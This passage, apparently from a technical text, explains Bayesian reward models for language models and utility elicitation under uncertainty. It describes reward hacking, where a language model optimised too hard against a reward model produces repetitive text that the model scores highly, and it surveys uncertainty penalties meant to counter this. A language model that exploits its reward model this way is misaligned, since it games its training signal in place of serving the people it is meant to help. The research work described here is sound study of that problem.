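Samplers such as ValueWalk work for problems with a few hundred states. Developers of language models need a utility for every possible answer to every possible prompt, so they use a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Most give only a single estimate of the score. Bayesian versions also estimate how far off it might be, but their prior is usually on the network's weights, which makes it hard to tell what it implies about people.

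### One score for each answer

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large amount of text. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers called features, and a new final layer combines these into a score $r$. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that someone prefers the first answer to the second with probability

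$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This is the softmax rule with two options and α fixed at 1, called the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance.

Developers use the reward model to pick the best of many answers, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe a language model trained too long against one reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, it produced a long loop of phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward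 model scored this at 7.1, while a larger reward model used as a proxy for human preferences scored it at −0.9.

A single score doesn't show where such errors are likely. If a reward model gives two answers the same score, people may be evenly split between them, or the answers may be unlike anything in the training data. Collecting more comparisons would fix the lack of data but not the disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses the choice rule to account for disagreement between people and counts only the lack of data as uncertainty about the score.

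### Substitutes for the full posterior

The full posterior would be a distribution over all the network's weights. Even a Gaussian approximation needs a covariance for every pair of weights. For a billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ numbers, which would take up about two million terabytes. MCMC avoids storing these covariances, but each step would require running the network on the comparisons again, and a random walk through a billion dimensions needs very many steps. Researchers therefore treat only a small part of the network as uncertain, or train several networks and compare them.

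An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. To save computation, one ensemble in *RewardUQ* keeps the language model fixed and trains 20 small networks on its features. A penalty keeps each network near its random starting point so that they stay different. A second penalty keeps the scores near zero, because comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined. A network that scores two answers at 3 and 1 predicts the same choices as one that scores them at 103 and 101, but the 100-point gap between the networks would look like uncertainty. A more basic weakness of ensembles is that optimisation can exploit all the members at once, as happened in earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues. This is unsurprising when the members share the same data and similar pretrained networks.

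A second approach adds a small correction to the network and treats only the correction as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $BA$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts about 6 million such added weights with the one billion attention weights that an earlier method had to handle. The method, Laplace-LoRA, gives each added weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. It finds the best-fitting weights by ordinary training, then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around them. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) writes it, the covariance is

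$$\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $F$ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The full $F$ would still be too large, so the method treats each layer separately and builds its part of $F$ from two smaller matrices, as *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. The variance of a score is then $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ lists how much the score changes with each weight.

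Suppose λ is 1 and the comparisons contribute 99 to $F$ for one weight and nothing for another. The first weight then has a posterior variance of 0.01, while the second keeps its prior variance of 1. An unfamiliar answer's score has a high variance if it depends on weights like the second one. The size of that variance depends on λ, so the warning that the score is uncertain comes largely from the prior.

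Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on a reward model with 70 million weights, trained on labels from a larger reward model. A language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the smaller reward model chose the best from samples of increasing size. When it used plain scores, the larger model's ratings of the chosen answers eventually fell as the samples grew. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the scores reduced this decline considerably. Because the training labels came from a model, the test did not include human disagreement or changing standards.

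The Bayesian last layer is simpler. It keeps the language model fixed and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of the final layer. There are usually only a few thousand of these weights, so the covariance is small enough to compute.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let all the weights change, but only in a few combinations. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and records how the weights move. It keeps 200 directions that capture most of this movement, which reduces the covariance to a table of 40,000 numbers. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the Gaussian after each new choice.

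Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 control tasks, such as simulated walking and steering through mazes. The reward models were small networks with two layers of 64 units, and simulated annotators answered 60 questions per task. PreferenceEKF predicted new choices as well as or better than the alternatives. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble and over 40 times faster than MCMC on the last layer, mainly because it does not reprocess old comparisons. But policies trained on the inferred rewards performed about equally well regardless of method. With labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the choices well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

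### What a prior on weights assumes about people

For the Bayesian last layer, we can work out exactly what the prior on weights implies about utilities. If an answer's score is $w^{\top}z(y)$, where $z(y)$ is its list of features and each weight has variance $1/\lambda$, then before any comparisons the scores of two answers have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(r(y_1),r(y_2)\big)=\frac{z(y_1)^{\top}z(y_2)}{\lambda}$$

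This prior is a Gaussian process, like the one Levine and colleagues used for their simulated driver, but here the pretrained network's features determine which answers count as similar. The difference between two answers' scores has a prior standard deviation equal to the distance between their features divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the network gives a correct proof and a subtly flawed one almost the same features, then under the prior it is almost certain that people hardly care which they get. If the features are identical, no number of comparisons can change this, because the prior assigns zero probability to utility functions that score the two proofs differently.

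λ determines how strong people's preferences are likely to be. With λ at 0.01 and features one unit apart, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 10, which implies near-certain choices for most people, as in the earlier example about comfort. Few people would choose that assumption deliberately. The researchers behind *RewardUQ* chose λ by trying 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and keeping the value that gave the best results.

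The formulas printed in the paper imply two different priors. The formula for fitting the weights adds the penalty to the average loss per comparison, which makes the prior stronger as the data grow. With λ at 0.01 and 62,000 comparisons, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.04 for each weight. The formula for uncertainty uses the sum over comparisons, so the standard deviation is 10. The discrepancy is easy to overlook when researchers treat λ as a setting to tune and don't have to defend it as a belief about people.

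The implied prior over utilities is harder to describe when the weight prior covers larger parts of the network. Laplace-LoRA centres its prior on leaving the pretrained network's features unchanged. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) replaces the simple Gaussian with a sparse Gaussian process over the matrices $A$ and $B$, which changes the prior over utilities in a way that is hard to describe. PreferenceEKF's prior excludes any utility function that the network cannot reach along the method's 200 directions.

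Ordinary reward models, which have no explicit prior, also inherit preferences from the pretrained model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

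Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both networks with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further runs, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on a third network, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original network's abilities.

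The inherited preferences behave much like a prior that data overcome only slowly. They may last so long because few comparisons in the training data bear much on whether freedom is better than love, which leaves that preference nearly undetermined by the data. However, training a network is not exact Bayesian inference, so part of the gap could come from the training procedure.

If the pretrained features act as a prior, choosing better ones should matter more than refining the posterior. *RewardUQ* supports this. It compared the ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of eight LoRA corrections, a method that randomly switches off features, and a Bayesian last layer, using networks with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The main score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. The network's size and starting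 point mattered most, and no method was best in every setting.

The methods that kept the language model fixed gained most from starting with a network already trained as a reward model. With that start, the Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the LoRA ensemble when it started from a general-purpose network. The reward models used as starting points had learned from about 26 million comparisons, so their features partly reflected earlier evidence about preferences. The researchers did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models.

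### Priors on factors and on probabilities

Two methods from February 2026 use priors that are easier to interpret. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the score as a sum of factors:

$$r(y)=\sum_k \theta_k(y)\,\Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k(y)$ is how strongly answer $y$ shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor across all answers. Both have Gamma priors, which allow no negative values and can put most of their probability near zero. For example, a Gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a shape parameter of 0.1 gives a 53 percent chance of a value below 0.01. The prior therefore assumes that people judge answers by a few good qualities. Requiring the total score to be positive restricts the model little, because comparisons don't determine its zero point.

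Duan and colleagues used variational inference to train this model on a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that it and an ordinary reward model predicted correctly, by number of training comparisons:

| Test | Ordinary, 40,000 | Non-negative, 40,000 | Ordinary, 400,000 | Non-negative, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8 | 74.2 | 72.1 | 77.0 |
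| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 73.2 |

On all four tests, the non-negative model trained on 40,000 comparisons did better than the ordinary one trained on 400,000. The gains were smaller on the newer Gemma 2, at 2.7 points on held-out comparisons and 4.0 on RewardBench after training on 40,000 comparisons. On a test where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the non-negative one.

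The Gamma prior probably does not explain all of this. Duan and colleagues report that their model beat a strong baseline even at extreme weights on the prior term, so some of the gain may come from the network's new structure. The prior also doesn't refer to length. It favours a small number of factors, and length could have been one of them if it had predicted people's choices well enough.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the prior directly on the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Their reward model reads several example comparisons before it scores a new pair, so a user can change the standards it scores by without retraining it. For each pair, it outputs a Beta distribution over the preference probability. The right prior would depend on the examples, but nobody can write it down, so they use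 a uniform prior, and a penalty with weight λ pulls the Beta distribution towards it during training.

They prove that, for a single comparison considered alone, the best average probability for the preferred answer is

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+1/\lambda}{2+1/\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, the limit is 2/3, which is what Bayes' theorem gives after one choice with a uniform prior. At λ = 0.1, it is 0.92, as if the person had made the same choice ten times. The preferred version of the method also divides λ by the number of examples. With 16 examples and λ = 0.1, one recorded choice counts as 160, and the limit is 0.994. The prior prevents the model from becoming completely certain, but λ determines how close to certainty it gets.

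The model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 70.8 percent with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2 percent with no examples, so the new model's advantage is its flexibility. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers, it followed the reversed standard on up to 89 percent of new pairs, which a fixed reward model cannot do.

The researchers also reversed only some of the examples and measured how closely the share of reversed judgements matched the share of reversed examples. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.10 with the pull towards the prior and 0.25 without it. Whether this closer match is an improvement depends on why the examples conflict. If 30 percent of them are reversed because people disagree, matching that share may be reasonable, but if the reversals are one person's mistakes, the model should reverse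 none of its judgements.

### The penalty as a prior over outputs

Another prior enters when developers use the reward model to train a language model. If training only maximised the score, the best possible result would be a model that always gave the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, they maximise

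$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(y)]-k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $k$ is the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution has the form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/k}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

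$$k\log Z-k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Training is therefore a form of variational inference, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/k}$ in place of the likelihood.

Suppose the original model gives a dull answer with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1, and the helpful answer scores two points more. The trained model gives the helpful answer 45 percent of the time when $k$ is 1 and 86 percent of the time when $k$ is 0.5. If the original model gave every answer the same probability, the formula would be the softmax rule with α equal to $1/k$.

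This prior is over what the language model writes, and the posterior represents no uncertainty about what people want. The reward function is fixed, so a developer can combine a strong prior over outputs with complete confidence in a poor reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading offers little guidance on choosing $k$ and does not explain why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model.

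The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the reward function that would turn any one language model into any other. Christian and colleagues estimated the function that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, giving more weight to words that either model was likely to use. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. A developer who builds both the reward model and the language model on Gemma therefore brings in Gemma's leanings from both, and a perfect reward model would remove only one source.

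### When uncertainty raises a score

If the reward is uncertain, the developer needs a single number to put in place of $r$ in the formula for $\pi^*$. The obvious choice is its average, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the Bayesian reading of the penalty can lead to a higher one. In that reading, an answer passes an imaginary test of being optimal with probability proportional to $e^{r/k}$. If $r$ is uncertain, the probability of passing is an average over its possible values, so the effective score is

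$$\tilde r=k\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/k}\big]$$

For a Gaussian reward with mean $m$ and variance $v$, we can find this average by completing the square. The exponent in the integral is

$$\frac rk-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2v}=-\frac{\big(r-m-v/k\big)^2}{2v}+\frac mk+\frac{v}{2k^2}$$

The first term on the right describes a Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean, so it integrates to the same constant as before. The average of $e^{r/k}$ is therefore $e^{m/k+v/(2k^2)}$, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $k$ gives

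$$\tilde r=m+\frac{v}{2k}$$

Uncertainty raises the score, especially when $k$ is small. A Gaussian reward has no upper limit, so $e^{r/k}$ can't strictly be the probability of passing a test, but the formula still holds.

Cautious methods instead lower the score when the reward is uncertain. In the version that Hahami and colleagues derive, an imaginary adversary chooses a new reward distribution to minimize the expected reward plus $k$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The resulting score is $-k\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/k}]$, where the expectation is over the original distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, this equals $m-v/(2k)$.

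The difference comes from what each method assumes about the unknown reward. Suppose one answer is certain to have a reward of 2, while another is equally likely to have 0 or 4. The original model gives both the same probability, and $k$ is 1:

| Method | Effective score of the uncertain answer | How often the trained model gives it | Implied chance that its reward is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
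| Imaginary test | 3.3 | 79% | 98% |
| Imaginary adversary | 0.7 | 21% | 2% |

The imaginary test raises the score because passing it would be evidence of a high reward. An answer with a reward of 4 is about 55 times as likely to pass as one with a reward of 0, so an analyst who assumes that the uncertain answer passed becomes 98 percent sure that its reward is 4. But nobody has run the test, so there is no new evidence about the reward. The adversary makes the opposite assumption, also without evidence.

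Neither correction follows from the original training objective, which depends on the average reward, so averaging over the uncertainty only replaces $r$ with $m$. The imaginary test instead averages $e^{r/k}$ before dividing by $Z$. This gives more weight to reward functions with a large $Z$, as leaving out the softmax denominator did in Ramachandran and Amir's formula.

Expected-utility theory also supports using the average if the score is a utility, because the utility scale already reflects how the person feels about risk. A correct posterior average also accounts for the risk of picking an answer whose score is high by mistake. Suppose the true quality of answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer scores 3 with an error of 0.5, and another scores 3.5 with an error of 2. Their posterior averages are 2.4 and 0.7, so the first is the better choice even without an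 added penalty for uncertainty.

Caution is therefore warranted because the posterior is probably wrong. A reward model with an unsuitable prior may not lower the scores of strange answers enough, and a search through thousands of answers will find the ones it overrates most. A penalty for uncertainty partly corrects this, provided the posterior reflects uncertainty about those answers.

Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of their cautious formula. A very large $k$ gives the average score, a $k$ close to zero gives the lowest, and a Gaussian reward gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. They recommend $1/(2k)$ as the default multiple but did not test it in experiments. This default also assumes the same $k$ for the adversary and the training penalty, a choice they acknowledge making for simplicity.

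The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate when a few members of an ensemble disagree with the rest. Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 4, two give it −2, and $k$ is 0.5. The exact cautious score is −1.2, but the Gaussian formula gives −3.6, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

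## Asking questions and making decisions with uncertain utilities

An adviser who is unsure what someone wants still has to recommend something, and often has time to ask a few questions first. The posterior over the person's utilities can guide both the questions and the recommendation, so the prior affects both.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant books tickets for a traveller who is equally likely to value an hour at 10 or 30 euros. On the original menu, the train is then worth either 5 euros less than the bus or 5 euros more, so the assistant expects to gain nothing by choosing the train. With a reliable answer about the value of an hour, it would book the train half the time and gain 5 euros over the bus each time, so the answer is worth 2.50 euros on average.

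This figure is the question's value of information: how much the adviser expects the best decision to improve once the answer is in. Chajewska and colleagues used it to choose questions in their work on prenatal testing. Suppose the program can ask whether a woman's utility for outcome $o$ is at least $s$. If $EU(\pi)$ is the expected utility of strategy π, averaged over the current distribution of utility functions, the question is worth

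$$P(u_o\ge s)\max_\pi EU(\pi\mid u_o\ge s)+P(u_o<s)\max_\pi EU(\pi\mid u_o<s)-\max_\pi EU(\pi)$$

A strategy here specifies which test to have and what to do after each result. The program finds the best strategy under its current distribution over utility functions. It then estimates the loss from stopping there by drawing utility functions from that distribution and comparing the recommended strategy with the best one for each. If the average loss is below a threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution and starts again. A question can use infinitely many values of $s$, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best value is always one at which two strategies are equally good, so the program only has to check a short list.

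They tested the program on the 51 women in their database, using four fifths of them to estimate the prior and treating the rest as new patients. With a loose threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age assumed for the mother. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04, but the largest was 0.28. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, that is as bad as moving 28 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. A stricter threshold raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and reduced the largest loss to 0.087.

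The questions were also fairly easy to answer. A conventional standard gamble moves toward the probability at which the patient has no preference, where people make the most mistakes. The probability in the program's first question was on average 0.41 away from that point.

Its stopping rule uses an expected loss that the program calculates from its own posterior. This predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program did not generally stop too early. But if a woman's utilities are rare in the database, the program can predict a small loss when her actual loss is large.

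### How the prior selects the data

If the assistant gives the 30-euro value a prior probability of 0.1, a reliable answer is worth only 50 cents, and at 0.01 it is worth 5 cents. If interrupting the traveller is as bad as losing one euro, the assistant should ask only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, it books the bus without asking. A traveller who values an hour at 30 euros then loses 5 euros on every trip, and because the assistant makes all the bookings, the traveller never makes a choice that would reveal the mistake.

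A bad prior distorts how an analyst interprets the answers to a survey with fixed questions. If the analyst also uses the prior to choose the questions, it can keep them from getting the answers that would correct it. In this example, it helps to count the answer's value for later decisions. If the answer will guide a hundred trips, it is worth 50 euros at a prior of 0.1, and the assistant should ask.

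Unreliable answers make the problem worse. Suppose the traveller answers according to the softmax rule, with α at 0.2, and so gives the right answer 73 percent of the time. With an even prior, one answer is worth 1.16 euros instead of 2.50. With a prior of 0.1, a single answer is worth nothing, because an answer of 30 euros raises the probability only to 0.23 and the assistant still books the bus. Three such answers in a row would raise the probability to 0.69 and change the booking, so a plan to ask three times is worth about 11 cents a trip, but a program that evaluates questions one at a time would never ask the first.

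Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, dealt with this by treating the whole interview as a sequential decision problem. The person's utility function is a hidden state that never changes, and at each step the adviser either asks something or makes a final decision. If $P$ is the adviser's current distribution over utility functions, its value is

$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\ \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}$$

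where $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$, $r$ is an answer, $P_r$ is the distribution after that answer and γ is a discount factor. Because $V$ appears on both sides, a question gets credit for later questions that it makes worth asking.

Boutilier gives an example in which looking only one step ahead fails. Six outcomes form a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities below 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. The adviser can choose a gamble that gives either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe seventh outcome with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. Before any questions, the safe outcome has an expected utility of 0.75 and each gamble has 0.35. One reliable answer can at best narrow the six pairs to two, which raises the best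 gamble's expected utility to 0.725. Since this is still below 0.75, no single answer changes the decision, and an adviser that looks one step ahead asks no questions. Two or three reliable answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, while each question would lower utility by only 0.02.

Planning the whole interview takes a lot of computation. A problem with four outcomes needed more than three hours of preparation, although the program could then choose each question in a fraction of a second. Boutilier's approximations were also loose enough that the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

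Even perfect planning would depend on the prior. As Boutilier notes, a question about values outside the range that the adviser considers possible has no value, because neither answer can change the adviser's beliefs. If the adviser is certain that a utility lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and it is really 0.9, the adviser will never ask whether it is above 0.8. A value with zero prior probability therefore stays at zero partly because the adviser never asks about it. One safeguard is to ask everyone a few fixed questions, or to ask a random sample of people extra ones. Judged by the prior, these questions waste people's time, but they can expose errors that the adviser's chosen questions would miss.

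### Averaging over utility functions

When the questions stop, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over the posterior. Boutilier calls this average expected expected utility. It is easy to compute because expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of outcomes:

$$EEU(d)=\sum_o P(o\mid d)\,\mathbb E[u(o)]$$

To choose an option, the adviser needs only the mean utility of each outcome. But an average over several utility functions depends on their scales, and a person's choices don't determine the unit of each function. Suppose one hypothesis, with probability 0.6, gives option A a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0, and another, with probability 0.4, gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. A then has the higher mean utility, 0.6 to B's 0.4. Doubling the second function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises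 B's mean to 0.8, above A's 0.6.

The choice of unit can have the same effect unnoticed. Suppose the assistant gives the 30-euro value a probability of 0.6 and the 10-euro value a probability of 0.4. In euros, the train's utility relative to the bus is +5 or −5, with an average of +1, so the assistant books the train. But the assistant could equally well measure utility in hours of travel. Ten euros is worth a third of an hour at the 30-euro value and a whole hour at the 10-euro value, so the train's relative utility is +0.17 or −0.5 hours. The average is −0.1, so the assistant books the bus.

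The better unit depends on why the assistant is unsure. If it doesn't know how busy the traveller is, a euro probably matters about equally under both hypotheses, so euros are a sensible unit. If it doesn't know how rich the traveller is, hours are a better unit. Ticket choices show only the exchange rate between time and money, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when such averages give sensible decisions. Averaging needs what Boutilier's earlier paper calls "calibration assumptions", which make utilities comparable across hypotheses. Both that paper and Chajewska and colleagues put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale has a clear meaning if every hypothesis agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst. As in a standard gamble, an outcome with a utility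 of 0.7 is then as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome. An option's average utility is the overall chance of the best outcome in gambles that the person would accept in its place, and the person prefers a higher chance under every hypothesis.

In the example with A and B, a different option is best under each hypothesis, so the adviser needs two outside outcomes to fix the scale. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 on the common scale under the first hypothesis, which has probability 0.6, and B is better than A by 0.4 under the second, which has probability 0.4. B is then the better choice, because 0.4 times 0.4 is more than 0.6 times 0.2. This comparison assumes that getting the best outcome instead of the worst matters equally under both hypotheses. No choice could confirm this, because only one of the hypotheses is true of the person.

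### The mean reward and the observed behaviour

The same averaging works in sequential problems. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss, where the loss is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the person's true reward function. The proof relies on the fact that a fixed policy's long-run value is a weighted sum of the rewards:

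$$V^\pi(R)=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$$

where $T^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under policy π. The policy's average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the average reward, $V^\pi(\mathbb E[R])$. The loss is $V^*(R)-V^\pi(R)$, and its first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises $V^\pi(\mathbb E[R])$ also minimises the expected loss.

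This shows that the expected loss is as low as possible from every starting state. The printed theorem goes further and covers other ways of combining the losses from different states, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. That part is wrong. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and an assistant chooses X or Y in each of two starting states:

| | Loss if the first function is true | Loss if the second function is true |
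|---|---|---|
| X in the first state | 0 | 1 |
| Y in the first state | 1.1 | 0 |
| X in the second state | 0 | 1.1 |
| Y in the second state | 1 | 0 |

Maximising the mean reward means choosing X in the first state and Y in the second, which gives a combined loss of 1 whichever reward function is true. Choosing X in both states gives a combined loss of 0 or 1.49, depending on which function is true, for an average of 0.74. The theorem still holds if the losses are added.

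Choi and Kim objected that the best policy for the posterior mean reward can contradict the observed behaviour. In their example, five states form a chain with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is always to try to move right. An analyst sees the agent try to move right in every state and knows that the three middle rewards are zero. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end once it is there. The best policy for the MAP estimate matches the observed behaviour.

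Staying at the left end is worthwhile if its reward is more than about a quarter of the reward at the right end. If both rewards can be anywhere between 0 and 1, only about 13 percent of pairs make the observed behaviour optimal. These pairs form a convex region, so the average of any of them is also in the region. The posterior mean falls outside the region only because the softmax rule gives some probability to reward functions under which the person made mistakes.

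The theorem and the objection are therefore compatible. If α is right, the person may have made mistakes, and the policy with the lowest expected loss should sometimes differ from what they did. Choi and Kim's demonstrator made no mistakes, and an analyst who knew this would set α very high, which would move nearly all of the posterior, and its mean, into the region. The theorem does not apply to an analyst who only wants to reproduce the behaviour, because that is a different goal.

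α matters to the average in another way too. Fixing it at 1 sets the unit of reward, so the posterior mean gives more weight to hypotheses under which the person chooses decisively, and people can be decisive about trivial things.

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on their grid worlds and report that the MAP estimate was consistently better. The table shows the value lost by following each estimate:

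| Grid and number of regions | Uniform prior, mean | Uniform prior, MAP | True Gaussian prior, mean | True Gaussian prior, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24, 36 regions | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 by 24, 144 regions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 by 32, 64 regions | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 by 32, 256 regions | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With the true prior, the MAP estimate did better on all four problems, and its weights were slightly more accurate. With the uniform prior, it lost more value on one problem, and its weights were less accurate on all four.

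If the prior and the likelihood are both right, no method can beat the exact posterior mean on average, so something else must explain the results with the true prior. The softmax rule did not fit a demonstrator who always followed the best policy. The random walk that estimated the mean may also have stopped too early, since Choi and Kim report that it took much longer to converge than their method. Each result averages only ten sets of demonstrations, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

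### Rules that rely less on the prior

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that good priors over utility functions are often too hard to build, and that an adviser can more easily find upper and lower limits for each utility. They recommend minimax regret. The regret of an option is how much better the person's best option would have been. For each option $x$, the adviser finds the largest regret under any utility function in the set $U$ that the limits allow, and then chooses the option for which this is smallest:

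$$\min_x\ \max_{u\in U}\ \max_{x'}\ \big[u(x')-u(x)\big]$$

Suppose the assistant knows only that the traveller values an hour at between 5 and 50 euros. The train's utility relative to the bus is then between −7.5 and +15 euros. The largest possible regret is 15 euros for the bus and 7.5 euros for the train, so the assistant books the train. The traveller then loses at most 7.5 euros, provided that their value of time is within the assumed range.

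This guarantee can lead to a worse choice on average. If travellers of this kind value an hour at 15 euros on average, the train costs them an average of 2.50 euros more than it is worth, but the assistant still books it because a few might value an hour at 50. The limits now affect the decision partly as a prior would. If the assistant lowers the upper limit from 50 euros to 34, the largest regret for the bus falls to 7 euros and the assistant recommends the bus instead. An upper limit is not obviously easier to justify than a probability, and small changes in it can affect the recommendation just as much.

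Minimax regret also depends on the scale of the utilities. If the assistant measures utility in hours, the largest regret is 0.3 hours for the bus and 1.5 hours for the train, so the assistant books the bus.

A stranger problem is that adding an option nobody takes can change the recommendation. Suppose a coach costs 20 euros less than the bus and takes an hour longer. For a traveller who values an hour at 5 euros, the coach is 15 euros better than the bus and 22.5 euros better than the train. Measured in euros again, the largest regret is now 15 for the bus, 22.5 for the train and 45 for the coach, so adding the coach makes the assistant switch from the train to the bus. Averaging over a posterior avoids this problem because it scores each option independently of the others.

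Boutilier and colleagues argue that minimax regret is very effective for choosing questions, and that a fairly small number of answers can make the largest regret very small. They therefore consider the common worry that the rule is too cautious largely unfounded. Their best strategy was to ask about the utilities that determine the current recommendation's largest regret, which took fewer questions than repeatedly halving the widest range. In the choice between bus and train, asking whether an hour is worth more than 20 euros reduces the largest regret from 7.5 euros to zero, whatever the answer. The assistant with a prior of 0.1 never asked about a high value of time, but under this rule it asks as long as the limits allow one. The drawback is that the traveller has to answer questions about very unlikely possibilities.

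An assistant can instead keep the posterior and put a limit on bad outcomes. For example, it might refuse any option that has more than a 5 percent chance of leaving the traveller over 5 euros worse off than the bus would. Suppose the alternative to the bus is a 60-euro railcard. In the long run, the card leaves the traveller 90 euros better off if they value an hour at 30 euros, and 10 euros worse off if they value it at 10. If the lower value has a 10 percent chance of being correct, the limit rules out the card, even though its expected gain is 80 euros. The prior affects this rule only through the probability of a bad outcome, but it often determines that probability, because a handful of choices provides little evidence about rare possibilities. Penalising uncertainty in the scores of language-model outputs is a softer version of the same idea.

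### Leaving the decision to the person

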